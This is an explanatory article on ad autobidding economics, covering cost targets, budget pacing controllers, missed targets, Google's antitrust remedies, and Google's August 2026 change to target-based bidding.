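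With an $8 target, the advertiser gets A, B and C for $240 and earns $210. It pays an average of $8 per conversion with either the flat bid or the target, but the target brings ten more conversions. The proof for a single advertiser applies the same reasoning to any flat bid. If the advertiser enters the same number as a target, its average price stays the same and it gets more conversions. The platform's revenue is now the target times the number of conversions, so it can earn more only by selling more, and a reserve price would reduce sales. Even with the overly loose $10 target, the advertiser earns $180, more than with the best flat bid.

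The platform often gains too. In the example, it collects $240 from the target and $160 from the flat bid. But Mehta and Perlroth construct a market where the target brings in less revenue. Half of the conversions there cost $2 or less and 90% cost $10 or less, and the advertiser values each at, say, $100. For each conversion on offer, the platform collects about $9 from a flat bid and $4.60 from a target. Most conversions in this market are cheap, so the platform gains more from raising their price than from selling the few expensive ones.

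With several advertisers, the main proof works only if the platform can set a different reserve for each search and each bidder. The advertiser's choice depends only on what it believes the platform will do, so an honest platform can also lose sales if advertisers distrust it. If a platform announces a $9 reserve and keeps it, an advertiser who expected the platform to drop the reserve sets an $8 target and buys nothing.

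### Evidence from *United States v. Google*

A US antitrust case against Google produced evidence on whether advertisers have reason for this distrust. On August 5, 2024, a federal judge found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads, which appear as text on results pages. *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides by Google's expert economist, Mark Israel, quotes the finding that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level".

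According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, Google adjusted its auctions for years in ways that raised text ad prices without advertisers noticing. It deliberately kept each increase small so that advertisers would mistake it for ordinary fluctuation. In 2014 it also stopped letting advertisers opt out of expanded keyword matching, so they could no longer bid only on searches that matched their keywords exactly or nearly so. This put more bidders into each auction and raised prices.

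These findings support part of Mehta and Perlroth's premise by showing that Google changed its auctions without telling advertisers, who could not easily detect the changes. But they do not show that Google read an individual advertiser's bid and then raised that advertiser's reserve price, as the platform does in the model. It is also hard to use the findings to explain why advertisers chose average targets, because the price increases can hardly have caused distrust if advertisers didn't notice them. Advertisers did complain at trial that pricing was a "black box", though, and Mehta and Perlroth suggest that some may choose targets out of a general worry about small changes they can't observe.

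A target gives some protection against such changes. Suppose a platform raises every price in the four-block example by 10%. An advertiser with a flat $15 bid still buys A, B and C, and pays $264 instead of $240. An advertiser with a $10 target gets 33 conversions instead of 36, and the platform's revenue falls from $360 to $330. The platform gains from the increase only if this advertiser raises its target to win back the lost conversions. At an $11 target, the advertiser gets 36 again and pays $396. An advertiser who wrongly attributes the lost conversions to ordinary competition might well raise its target.

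The remedies are meant to make such changes visible. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report certain changes in its text ad auctions periodically to the plaintiffs and a technical committee. For each change, Google must include its public disclosure or explain why none is necessary. Google doesn't have to report experiments, but it must disclose changes that result from them. The plaintiffs can challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate, and the rules must protect Google's trade secrets. The provision covers changes to the auction and doesn't mention autobidding software.

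The judge refused to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on searches or restore exact keyword matching. As a reason not to restore exact matching, the opinion cites testimony from a Google vice president that autobidding largely removes the need for it.

If disclosure and audits made Google's rules fully credible, Mehta and Perlroth's reason for preferring a target would disappear. That will take time. The plaintiffs, advised by the technical committee, must first propose which changes Google has to report and how often. In August 2026, the parties were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's members and staff, according to a U.S. Department of Justice (2026) status report. Both sides have also appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for arguments as soon as December 9.

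Much will depend on which changes Google has to report. The judge suggested focusing on launches of new ad features or on changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's prices by more than some percentage. A threshold of 5% per change would miss five separate increases of 2%, which together raise prices by about 10%, and the judge found that Google had raised prices in small steps like these.

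## How budgets and cost targets are enforced, and how often they are missed

When an advertiser sets a $120 daily budget and a $10 target CPA, the platform can reliably enforce only the budget. The budget counts money already charged, so the platform can track how much remains and stop the ads when it runs out. The cost target depends on conversions that nobody has seen yet, because a person who clicks today may buy next week or never. Stopping the ads also doesn't repair a missed target. If a campaign has spent $300 on 20 conversions, the average stays at $15 until cheaper conversions bring it down.

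The platforms accordingly make firmer promises about spending limits than about cost targets. Google's *About spending limits* says advertisers will "never pay more than" their spending limits. For a target CPA, Google says only that it "will try to keep" the average at the target. Meta's *Bid Strategy* warns that adherence to a cost cap, its limit on average cost per result, "is not guaranteed". The same difference would apply to other bounded AI agents, because an operator can cut off a resource that it meters, but a limit on results holds only as well as the agent can predict those results.

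### The feedback loop

To spread a budget over the day, an autobidder repeats four steps:

1. Bid in the next auctions, using the current multiplier.
2. Add up what those auctions cost.
3. Compare the spending with the pace that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the day.
4. Lower the multiplier if spending is ahead of that pace, raise it if spending is behind, and bid again.

Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple version called dual gradient descent. It applies to a profit maximizer with a budget, which bids v/(1 + α), where v is the value of the click and α is the budget's shadow price. After each auction, the bidder updates α to

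max(α + η(p − B/m), 0).

Here p is what the bidder just paid, B/m is the budget divided by the number of auctions, and η sets the size of the correction. Paying more than B/m raises α and lowers the next bid. (The survey prints the difference the other way round, which would raise bids after overspending.)

Suppose the four blocks arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, so that each hour offers one conversion from each block, at $4, $8, $12 and $20. The budget is $120, or $12 an hour, and a conversion is worth $15 to the advertiser. To keep the run short, the bidder updates α once an hour, with η set to 0.02.

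| Hour | α | Bid per conversion | Buys from | Spending per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $15.00 | A, B, C | $24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | $12.10 | A, B, C | $24 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.48 | $10.14 | A, B | $12 |
| 9 and 10 | – | no bid | – | $0 |

By the end of hour 8, the bidder has spent exactly its $120 budget and stops. Because it started slowly, it has 18 conversions instead of the 20 that a steady $10 bid would have bought, and the advertiser goes two hours without ads.

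A larger η corrects faster but can overcorrect. With η at 0.05, the bidder gets 19 conversions. With η at 0.5, α jumps to 6 after the first hour and the bid falls to $2.14, which wins nothing, so α drops back to zero and the cycle repeats. That bidder also spends exactly $120 but gets only 15 conversions.

Many platforms use controllers borrowed from engineering instead. In the run above, α is η times the total overspending so far, which engineers call integral control. A proportional-integral controller also responds directly to the latest error, so it reacts sooner to a burst of traffic. A PID controller adds a third term for how fast the error is changing. The PID controller in Wu and colleagues' system weights the latest error at 0.5, the accumulated error at 0.1 and the rate of change at 0.05. Someone has to tune these weights, which don't come from the advertiser's optimization problem.

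A platform can also control spending by skipping auctions at random. In the example, a bidder that always bids $15 but enters only half the auctions spends about $12 an hour. It gets about 15 conversions for its $120, because it skips cheap conversions as often as expensive ones, whereas lowering the bid drops only the expensive ones. According to Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, the company's standard pacing enters every relevant auction and adjusts the bid. Advertisers can switch to accelerated delivery, which bids the maximum until the money runs out. In the example, the budget would run out in five hours and also bring 15 conversions.

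### How far a day's spending can exceed the daily budget

The platforms treat a daily budget as an average. For most campaigns, Google allows spending of up to twice the daily budget on any one day and 30.4 times the daily budget in a calendar month (the average month has 30.4 days). The daily limit has been twice the budget since October 4, 2017, according to Optmyzr's *AdWords can now spend twice your daily budget*.

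Meta evens out spending over a week. It can spend up to 75% over the daily budget on a good day, according to its *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, up from 25% previously. Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility* quotes Meta's notice that a week's spending won't exceed seven times the daily budget. If an advertiser turns on budget sharing, an ad set (a group of ads with its own budget) can also use up to 20% more by drawing on the other ad sets in the campaign. OpenAI, which sells ads in ChatGPT, applies the same daily limit as Google and adds a weekly one, according to its *Daily budgets*.

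For a daily budget of $10, the limits are:

| Campaign | Most in one day | Most over the longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google, most campaigns | $20 | $304 a month |
| Google, paying per conversion | no daily limit | $304 a month |
| Meta | $17.50 | $70 a week |
| Meta, with budget sharing | $21 | $84 a week |
| ChatGPT ads | $20 | $70 a week |

The advertiser pays for spending above the daily budget up to these limits, and Google covers any excess. If a campaign with a $10 budget receives $23 worth of clicks in a day because the system stopped it too late, Google bills $20 and covers the other $3. If clicks over the month come to $310, Google bills $304. Advertisers can't opt out of the daily variation, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*.

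The monthly guarantee is weaker if the advertiser changes the budget partway through the month. Say an advertiser has a daily budget of $10 for the first half of September and raises it to $20 on day 16. Google then allows $20 for each of the 15 remaining days, or $300, without deducting any earlier spending above the average. In the extreme case, the campaign has already spent $20 a day for 15 days, so the month costs $600 instead of the $450 expected from the two budgets.

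On June 1, 2026, Google changed the pacing of campaigns that run only on certain days. For a campaign with a $100 daily budget that ran on 20 days of the month, Google used to aim to spend $2,000. It now aims for $3,040, the full monthly limit, by spending more on the days the campaign runs. For a campaign with the same budget that runs on 10 days, the target rose from $1,000 to $2,000, the most the $200 daily limit allows. The change does not affect schedules that switch ads off only for certain hours. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Budget Pacing For Ad Scheduling* (2026) reproduces an earlier email in which Google planned to start phasing in the change on March 1.

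An advertiser who still wants to spend $2,000 over 20 days has to lower the daily budget to about $65.79. Google is right that its spending limits did not change, but these campaigns used to spend less than the monthly limit, and Google made that limit the software's spending target. Advertisers had relied on the old pacing, which was never a limit they had set, to keep their spending down.

### Why cost targets are missed

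A bidder can use the same kind of loop to meet a cost target. After each auction, it adds η(p − T·v) to the target's shadow price, where η is the step size, p is the amount paid, T is the target CPA and v is the predicted chance of a conversion. With a $10 target, a click with a 4% chance of a conversion justifies 40 cents of spending. If the click costs 80 cents, the shadow price rises and later bids fall. The 80-cent charge is known, but the 40 cents depends on a prediction that the bidder can check only against conversions that arrive later.

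**Prediction error.** Predictions that are consistently too high raise the cost of every conversion, but predictions that are right on average can also cause an autobidder to miss its target. Suppose two clicks each have a 4% chance of a conversion, and the model predicts 5% for one and 3% for the other. At $20 per expected conversion, the bids are $1.00 and 60 cents. If the highest rival bid for each click is 80 cents, the autobidder wins only the click with the 5% prediction. If it pays 80 cents for that click, the predicted cost per conversion is $16, but the actual average cost is $20.

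Han, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* that most bidding algorithms in the literature treat the value of a click as known. Their method sets aside half of the past data, measures the model's errors on it, and uses those errors to adjust each new prediction. This produces a high estimate of the click's value, which is surprising for a bidder that must avoid overpaying, though the adjustment can also lower the prediction. In tests on Alibaba data and on an e-commerce platform's own data, the method won more value with smaller violations than existing algorithms. These tests don't show what share of missed targets in live campaigns comes from prediction error.

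Conversion delay can make a campaign appear to miss its target. In an example from Google's *Finding success with Smart Bidding*, customers typically take seven days to convert. If only 60% of a week's conversions have arrived when someone checks, a campaign that is exactly on its $10 target appears to be paying $16.67 per conversion. The autobidder has to estimate the missing 40%, or it will cut its bids unnecessarily. If people really do stop buying, the autobidder may take days to detect it. Google advises advertisers to wait one or two full conversion cycles after changing a target before judging the result.

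**Few conversions.** Even a bidder with perfect predictions will often miss its target in a small campaign. Suppose a campaign spends exactly $10 for each conversion it expects, and customers convert independently of one another. Chance alone then gives these results:

| Expected conversions | Within 10% of target | More than 10% over target |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41% of the time | 33% |
| 100 | 70% | 17% |
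| 1,000 | over 99% | 0.2% |

If an advertiser follows Google's advice to judge a target over at least 30 conversions, there is still a one-in-three chance of an apparent overshoot. Google's *Bid strategy report for automated bidding strategies* recommends a longer period if the difference between target and actual CPA isn't statistically significant. Small campaigns also give the software less data to learn from. Wu and colleagues found that their system did worse than the older one in campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day, which were 2.8% of the total.

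**Shifts in demand.** If prices rise or customers lose interest in the morning, the bidder may not be able to make up the loss by evening. If the campaign that has paid $300 for 20 conversions with a $10 target can buy ten more at $4 each during the rest of the day, buying them all lowers its average only to $11.33. *HALO*, by researchers at the shopping platform Shopee, gives an example in which its bidder cut bids early and finished with 102% of the target return. Three other bidders reacted later and finished with between 76% and 93%. A return at 76% of target means paying about 31% too much.

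Advertisers cause some of the shifts. They change the budget or target of about a third of campaigns within a single day, according to *HALO*. Meta warns that its system needs time to learn the best bid after a budget change, and advises making at most two or three changes a day, early in the day. Google product manager Tal Akabas, however, said in October 2026 that changing the target or budget of an established campaign doesn't start a learning period, and that bids scale in proportion to the new target (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*).

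Proportional scaling is a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't always hit the new target. In the four-block example, the right bid for a $10 target is $20 per expected conversion. If the advertiser cuts the target to $9, scaling lowers the bid to $18, which wins nothing in block D. The average cost per conversion drops to $8, and the feedback loop has to raise the bid back to $20 to buy the two or three conversions in D that the new target allows. This fits Google's guidance that the bidder reacts at once to a new target but may take time to reach it.

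The limits can also break when separate budget and target systems are chained, so that one adjusts the other's bid. Suppose a campaign with a $120 budget and a $10 target averages $6 per conversion. The target system keeps raising its bid, while the budget system keeps scaling that bid back down. If the advertiser then doubles the budget, the budget system relaxes and the target system's inflated bid goes through. How often this happens in live campaigns is unclear. Submitting the lower of the two systems' bids avoids the problem, because neither system then acts on the other's output.

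### What the theory guarantees

Some bidding algorithms have a proven bound on how far they can miss. Aggarwal and colleagues cite one that Zhe Feng, Swati Padmanabhan and Di Wang published in 2023 for a bidder that maximizes value under a budget and a return target. Over m auctions, its total value falls short of the best possible by an amount of order √m, and it violates the return target by at most order √m·log m. A refined version violates neither the budget nor the return target.

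Ignoring constants, the bound on the violation over 10,000 auctions is about 920 times the highest value a single auction can have, or 9% of that value per auction. Over a million auctions, it is about 14,000 times that value, or 1.4% per auction. The miss therefore matters less as the campaign grows. But if a typical click is worth a tenth of the most valuable one, the miss is ten times as large relative to what the advertiser gets.

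The proof assumes that the auctions are truthful, that the bidder knows each click's value before bidding, and that values and prices follow the same distribution all day. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, and a sudden change in demand violates the last one.

If values and prices can change in any way, the guarantees are much weaker. For a bidder with only a budget, an algorithm from 2008 wins at least 1/(1 + log(U/L)) of the best possible total, where U and L are the highest and lowest value per dollar on offer. This holds if each payment is small compared with the budget. If conversions cost between $4 and $20, U/L is 5 and the bidder is guaranteed only 38% of the best total. The bidder still never exceeds its budget.

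### How often advertisers' targets are missed

Published miss rates come from one live test at a platform, a shared benchmark, and data from agencies and consultants. Wu and colleagues tested their bidder on Kuaishou. *HALO* used AuctionNet, a benchmark that Alibaba released, which simulates auctions from real bidding data. The consultant Igor Ivitskiy's firm, Doctor Ads, examined 32 Google Ads accounts that spent $59 million. His *Does Performance Max Hit Its Target CPA?* (2026) added a newer sample. Common Thread Collective's *Taylor Holiday and Andrew Faris Debate Meta Cost Controls* (2026) covers 253 Meta accounts that the agency manages, with $200 million in spending.

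| Source | Campaigns and period | What counts as a miss | Share that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, older bidder | Kuaishou, December 8–14, 2025 | CPA above target, weighted by spending | 10.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, new bidder | Same test | Same | 6.8% |
| *HALO*, nine bidders | AuctionNet, 7 test days, full budget | Return below target | 6% to 27% |
| Doctor Ads, Target CPA | Google, September 2024–February 2025 | CPA more than 10% above or below target | 66% |
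| Doctor Ads, Target ROAS | Same sample | Return below target | 73% |
| Ivitskiy, Search campaigns | Google, January–May 2026 | CPA more than 10% above target | 45.5% |
| Common Thread Collective, minimum ROAS | Meta, March 2025–July 2026 | Return more than 5% below target | 67% of accounts |

The Kuaishou figures are much lower than those from agencies and consultants, but the two sets are hard to compare. Weighting by spending gives more influence to large campaigns, which have more conversions and less random variation. The test covered 4,982 campaigns, and the paper does not report by how much campaigns missed their targets. Its totals are also slightly inconsistent. Conversions worth $20.0 million at a return of 2.22 imply about $9.0 million of spending, but the stated budget was $8.7 million.

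Wu and colleagues write that their system keeps every bid within the advertiser's limits because it clips each bid to a fixed range around the target CPA. That range can extend to three times the target, so clipping can't guarantee that the average CPA meets the target, and 6.8% missed it.

In the *HALO* results, the PID controller met the return target in 73% of cases, a Decision Transformer in 85% and *HALO*'s own bidder in 94%. A bidder that imitated past bids also reached 94%, but it averaged 23 conversions, compared with 31 for *HALO*'s. Every rate in the comparison is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests that each bidder was tested on 48 cases. If so, the difference between 85% and 94% is only four cases.

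Wu and colleagues also used AuctionNet, but their scores don't show how often bidders missed their cost targets. The score is the value won, multiplied by (target CPA / actual CPA)² if the bidder is over target. Buying all four blocks for $440 with a $10 target would score about 33, compared with 36 for staying on target. At full budget, their system scored 338 and a PID controller scored 240. Each score is the average of the best five of 30 trials, so it is higher than an advertiser should expect from a single trial.

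Only 34% of Target CPA campaigns in the Doctor Ads data landed within 10% of the target. This looks worse than it is, because even if bidding were on target on average, random variation would leave only 41% of campaigns with 30 conversions in that range. Campaigns that come in well under target, as often happens when the budget runs out first, also count as misses. But random variation would put about as many campaigns below the target as above it, and the median campaign was 10% over, with more than a third overshooting by more than 20%.

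Some of the overshoot may come from comparing campaigns with the wrong target. Google lets advertisers adjust a target CPA by device, so a campaign set to $10 with a 40% increase for mobile has a target of $14 on phones. If half its traffic is mobile, its overall target is $12, and a study that compares its results with $10 will show a 20% overshoot even if the campaign hits its target. Google reports the average target the software used, which is a better basis for comparison.

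Ivitskiy's results vary widely depending on which accounts are sampled. In the original sample, 71.3% of Performance Max campaigns and 26.3% of Search campaigns overshot their targets by more than 10%. In the newer sample, the Search figure was 45.5%, and the median Performance Max campaign came in 6% under its target, compared with 30% over in the original sample. Ivitskiy warns against reading the Performance Max change as an improvement in the product, since the two samples contain different campaigns.

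Common Thread Collective found the largest average miss. Advertisers using a cost cap on Meta paid 140% of their target on average, so one who set $78 paid about $108. Campaigns with a minimum ROAS reached 96.5% of their target overall, even though two thirds of the accounts fell more than 5% short, presumably because larger accounts did better. The agency blames the cost cap result on catalogs with products at many prices, which a single dollar target can't reflect. That doesn't explain why advertisers paid more than the target they set, though it could make $78 the wrong target for a mixed catalog.

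## Which limit governs when the budget runs out first

A campaign can stay far below its cost target because its budget runs out first. Google labels such a campaign "Limited by budget", meaning it would spend more at its target with a larger budget. In the four-block example, a $120 budget buys 20 conversions at an average of $6, so a $10 target has no effect on the bids.

In August 2026, Google changed its autobidders to aim for the target itself in these campaigns. An advertiser who entered a $10 target and had been paying $6 per conversion should now expect to pay closer to $10, so the same budget buys fewer conversions. The effect of a limit on any AI agent could likewise change while the number stays the same, because it depends on how the agent's operator interprets the limit.

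### Why scarce money beat the target

Vallaeys, in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, compares the autobidder to a colleague sent to buy office snacks with $100 and told to pay no more than $2 each on average. The colleague finds good snacks at $1 and buys a hundred. The $2 limit has no effect because the money runs out first, and in the same way, a target that isn't binding drops out of the bid formula. A colleague who tried to pay close to $2 each would buy only about fifty.

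A Google sales slide, posted in August by Mike Ryan of the Austrian agency and software vendor Smarter Ecommerce (smec), where he is an analyst, and reported by the trade site PPC Land, describes how this worked in practice. According to the slide, the system lowered a campaign's bids to stretch a tight budget, which led to cheaper conversions. The slide's heading warns that such a campaign can appear to overachieve "even while missing high quality demand". That is true of the four-block example, where the advertiser misses block C. But block C costs $120, so buying its 10 conversions would use the whole budget and leave nothing for the 20 in A and B.

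Many campaigns beat their targets. In the July podcast *Google's Smart Bidding Change*, Ryan and Scharmüller discuss thousands of campaigns in smec's client accounts. The share that fell short of their ROAS target shrank as conversion volume rose, to almost zero at high volumes, but the share that beat it stayed at 20% to 25% at every volume. Some of the campaigns that beat their target probably had plenty of budget, so tight budgets may not explain every case.

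### What Google changed

Google announced the change in June. The worldwide rollout ran from August 17 to August 27, according to the Google notice reproduced in Barry Schwartz's *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (2026). Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a $10 target CPA that has been paying $5 per conversion. If the advertiser does nothing, the cost per conversion will move closer to $10. On a budget of $100 a day, a rise all the way to $10 would cut daily conversions from 20 to 10.

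The change depends on the type of campaign:

| Campaign type | Behavior when the budget is tight |
|---|---|
| Search, Shopping, Performance Max, Travel, Demand Gen (ads on YouTube and other Google channels) | Aims for the target since August 2026 |
| Display, Hotel | Already aimed for the target |
| App, Video reach, Video view | Keeps the old behavior |

The change applies to Target CPA and Target ROAS, and in Demand Gen to a target cost per click. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says that it doesn't affect manual bidding, nor does it affect campaigns with enough budget, because their target already controls their bids. If several campaigns share a tight budget, the effect spreads evenly across them.

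From July 6, advertisers could use a Bid Target Adjustment Tool, which compares a campaign's target with its recent results and lets the advertiser replace the target. Google notified advertisers if any of their campaigns had been short of budget in the previous 12 months. The tool doesn't recommend a target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions because their results are too erratic. Google did not change anyone's target or budget, so the new behavior applied by default to anyone who missed the notice.

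An advertiser with a $10 target and a $5 actual cost has five options:

- Keep the $10 target and accept a cost closer to $10.
- Lower the target to $5 and keep roughly the current results.
- Choose a number in between, such as $7.
- Switch to Maximize conversions, which has no cost target.
- Raise the budget.

### What the autobidder may now be doing

Google has described the result it wants but has not published its method. To illustrate one simple possibility, suppose the autobidder now bids as if the budget were unlimited but enters only as many auctions as the budget can cover. In the four-block example, it would bid $20 per expected conversion, which would buy 36 conversions for $360. The $120 budget covers a third of that, so it would get 12 conversions, including two from block D at $20 each.

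Any other method that spends the full $120 at an average of $10 each also gets 12 conversions. The methods differ only in which conversions they buy and the price of each. If each conversion is worth $15, the advertiser's profit falls from $180 to $60.

Buying 20 conversions at $6 each or 12 at $10 each would respect both the budget and the target. An autobidder that maximizes conversions within those limits would choose the 20. One that settles on 12 is treating the target as a level to reach instead of an upper limit. The reward that JD.com uses to train its autobidder has a similar effect.

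Vallaeys, who co-founded the software vendor Optmyzr, lists four things that Google may have changed and the signs an advertiser might see:

| Possible change | What the advertiser would see |
|---|---|
| Higher bids in the same auctions | Clicks cost more, but the mix of searches stays similar |
| Entry into different auctions | New kinds of searches, places or devices, and a different conversion rate |
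| Different pacing, or a stronger reaction to the target | Spending moves to other hours, or costs reach a new target faster |
| A different split between channels | Performance Max or Demand Gen spends more on some channels and less on others |

Google may have combined several of these. According to Ryan and his colleague Christian Scharmüller, an autobidder with a fixed budget can lower an advertiser's return only by buying less valuable clicks or by paying more for each click. For example, a campaign that pays 20 cents per click and converts 4% of its clicks has a CPA of $5. Its CPA rises to $10 if clicks go up to 40 cents or only 2% of them convert.

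Google has confirmed part of this. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Video Q&A On August 17 Bidding Update* (2026) reproduces a statement by Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, that a campaign left at its old target may enter different auctions. Marvin says this would help it reach a "higher ROAS or the lower CPA target", which seems backwards, because a campaign that has been beating its target would move toward a lower ROAS or a higher CPA.

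Google's reports on missed auctions offer one way to test the illustration. They separate ads that didn't appear because the budget was too small from ads that ranked too low, often due to a low bid. Under the old logic, the advertiser in the example bids about $10 per expected conversion and loses C and D on rank. In the illustration, it wins every auction it enters but lacks the budget to enter two thirds of the auctions. If the illustration is right, the reports should show fewer losses to rank and more to budget.

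### Whether scaling becomes more predictable

Google mainly argues that advertisers could not tell what would happen when they raised a tight budget. Search Engine Land's *Google explains what advertisers should expect from Smart Bidding changes* reports that a larger budget could push a campaign from its unusually low cost back toward its stated target and make results fluctuate in the process. According to Optmyzr, the principle behind the change is that the same target should mean the same efficiency whether the budget is $50 or $500 a day.

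Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* gives an example from the practitioner Aaron Levy. A campaign with a $12 target pays $8 per conversion, but that cost might jump to $16 when the advertiser doubles the budget. This is an extreme case. If the campaign spends its whole budget before and after the change, it gets the same number of conversions for twice the money. The $16 cost is also above the $12 target, which a well-run autobidder should have prevented under the old logic too.

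The four-block example shows a milder version. The table assumes a $10 target and conversions worth $15 each. For the new logic, it uses the illustration above.

| Daily budget | Old logic | Profit | New logic | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 20 conversions at $6 | $180 | 12 at $10 | $60 |
| $240 | 30 conversions at $8 | $210 | 24 at $10 | $120 |
| $360 | 36 conversions at $10 | $180 | 36 at $10 | $180 |

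Google is right that the new logic is more predictable here. Each extra $120 brings 12 more conversions at the same average cost, up to a budget of $360, whereas under the old logic the second $120 brought 10 and the third brought 6. But the new pattern is smoother only because the advertiser gets fewer conversions at small budgets. It doesn't get more conversions than before at any budget in the table.

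Practitioners disagree about whether the old swings were a problem. Joey Bidner, a freelance Google Ads manager quoted by PPC Land, replied to Marvin that nobody has "frustration and confusion when scaling campaigns". Craig Graham, who works with online retailers and healthcare brands, saw value in matching results more closely to the target.

Search Engine Journal reports a different argument for the change from Ryan, who says the old system was too cautious and kept returning to the safest auctions when others would also have met the target. An autobidder that never bids on certain searches can't learn how well they convert, so entering more auctions might reveal good ones. The four-block example can't test this, because its prices and conversion rates are known in advance. If Ryan is right, the loss at small budgets could shrink as the autobidder learns.

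### Whether advertisers will spend more

Google's FAQ says that the change "will not directly result in increased spend". This is true for an advertiser who changes nothing, since a campaign that already spends its whole budget cannot spend more.

But the change gives advertisers a new reason to raise their budgets. Under the old logic in the table, the most profitable budget was $240, and tripling the budget from $120 to $360 left profit unchanged at $180. Under the new logic, the same increase triples profit from $60 to $180. Ryan and Scharmüller call this a carrot and a stick, because Google offers smoother growth to advertisers who raise their budgets, while those who don't get worse results than before.

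Lowering the target reduces spending. In the example, a target of $6 restores the original 20 conversions for $120, but an advertiser who cuts it to $5 gets about 13 conversions and spends only $67. The effect on Google's revenue depends on how many advertisers raise budgets and how many cut targets too far. Google has not published those numbers. Rijo argues that the change serves Google's revenue and mentions a 17% rise in Search revenue. That article appeared on October 10, before Google's parent company normally reports its third quarter, so the 17% probably describes a period before the change.

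Some of Google's sales material made stronger claims than its help pages. Ryan describes slides in which an advertiser raises its budget from 200 to 1,000 while its ROAS stays at exactly 10. He says they are not credible because returns diminish as spending grows. In the four-block example, the average holds steady only up to $360, when the autobidder has bought everything the target allows. Google similarly tells advertisers in its FAQ not to expect ever-higher budgets to be spent in full.

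### What happens to a tight budget with a loose target

Many advertisers had used the budget to control efficiency. They set a small budget and a loose target, so the autobidder bought only the best opportunities, and the target protected them if prices rose sharply. Vallaeys calls this "dual control" and considers its loss a real drawback of the change, though he accepts Google's case for predictability. In the discussion that Search Engine Journal reports, Kirk Williams asked whether Google was deliberately making the system "dumber" when the budget is limited.

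As a replacement, Google suggests either lowering the target to match recent results or switching to Maximize conversions. In the four-block example, each option gets 20 conversions for $120, as the old combination did. The results differ when prices change. The table shows conversions from a $120 budget, again using the illustration for the new logic.

| Prices | Old logic, $10 target | New logic, $6 target | Maximize conversions |
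|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Half as high | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| Up by half | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Four times as high | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

The $6 target does worse whenever prices move. When prices fall, the autobidder can buy all four blocks at an average of $5.50, so it spreads the budget across them instead of choosing the cheapest. When prices rise by half, it buys only block A and leaves $60 unspent, although block B would still be worth buying at $12. The advertiser can fix both problems by changing the target, but only after noticing the price change.

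Maximize conversions adapts as well as the old combination until prices rise steeply. At four times the original prices, conversions in block A cost $16 each, and the autobidder keeps buying them even though they are worth only $15. The old $10 target would have stopped it. The critics are right that Google removed something useful, but advertisers with fixed budgets can recover most of the benefit by switching to Maximize conversions, provided that someone monitors the average cost. Vallaeys, whose company sells software that monitors results and adjusts targets, recommends using a separate tool of this kind.

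The change is harder on advertisers whose own figures differ from Google's. Ryan describes a client that measures sales with Adobe's software. Google reported a ROAS well above the client's target, but by its own figures, the client only just broke even on its ads. If Google's reported return falls to the target, the client will lose money, even though the campaign will appear to be meeting its target.

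### Evidence from the first weeks

*Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports the most recent public data, smec figures that Ryan and Scharmüller presented on October 20. Before the change, the median budget-limited campaign beat its ROAS target by about 20%. Within three weeks, it was roughly on target. If the target stayed the same, each dollar of advertising now brings in about a sixth less revenue, which is a large loss but much smaller than the halving in Google's example.

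The fall was also faster than smec expected. In early August, Ryan had told advertisers not to expect a sudden change on that date and to wait 30 to 60 days before judging the results. The October podcast concludes that Google diagnosed the problem correctly and delivered what it promised, but not gradually.

Comparing results with the target is not enough to show how much advertisers lost, because Google had spent six weeks encouraging them to raise ROAS targets to match recent results. An advertiser who raised a target by 20% would end up on target without losing any revenue. Click prices are better evidence that something else changed, since a higher ROAS target normally lowers bids. *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reports smec's September finding that the median click price rose in budget-limited campaigns relative to other campaigns. At one British homeware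 retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17 pence to 27 pence in a week, though one retailer is weak evidence of the typical increase.

Ryan's explanation is that budget-limited campaigns stopped buying many cheap clicks, which then became available to everyone else. If so, the change helped competitors with larger budgets. In the smec data, budget-limited campaigns also lost fewer auctions to low rank, as the illustration predicts.

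*Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026), by the agency Amsive, reports results that only partly match smec's. It compares the week of August 17–23 with the average of the previous three weeks, across hundreds of campaigns and millions of dollars in spending. On Search, clicks cost 4% more, the conversion rate fell 15% and CPA rose 21%. Nearly four fifths of Search spending that week went to campaigns that Google labeled as short of budget. These campaigns paid more per click and got fewer clicks, as in smec's data, but they lost more auctions on rank and fewer for lack of budget, the opposite of smec's result.

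Amsive suggests that competition became stronger. If rivals bid more, a campaign could pay more per click and still lose more often on rank. Advertisers who tightened their targets before August 17 would also lose more auctions on rank, and Amsive had adjusted some of its own clients' targets. The two datasets cover different clients and periods, so neither rules out the other, and Google's method remains uncertain.

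Google says the change does not affect how campaigns with room in their budgets bid. In Amsive's data, these campaigns got cheaper clicks, which fits Ryan's explanation, but far fewer of those clicks converted and their CPA still rose. The new bidding logic may therefore not explain all of the CPA increase in budget-limited campaigns. Target CPA campaigns also stayed close to their earlier results, even though the change covers them. The return on Target ROAS campaigns fell 32%, but Amsive cautions that this group is small.

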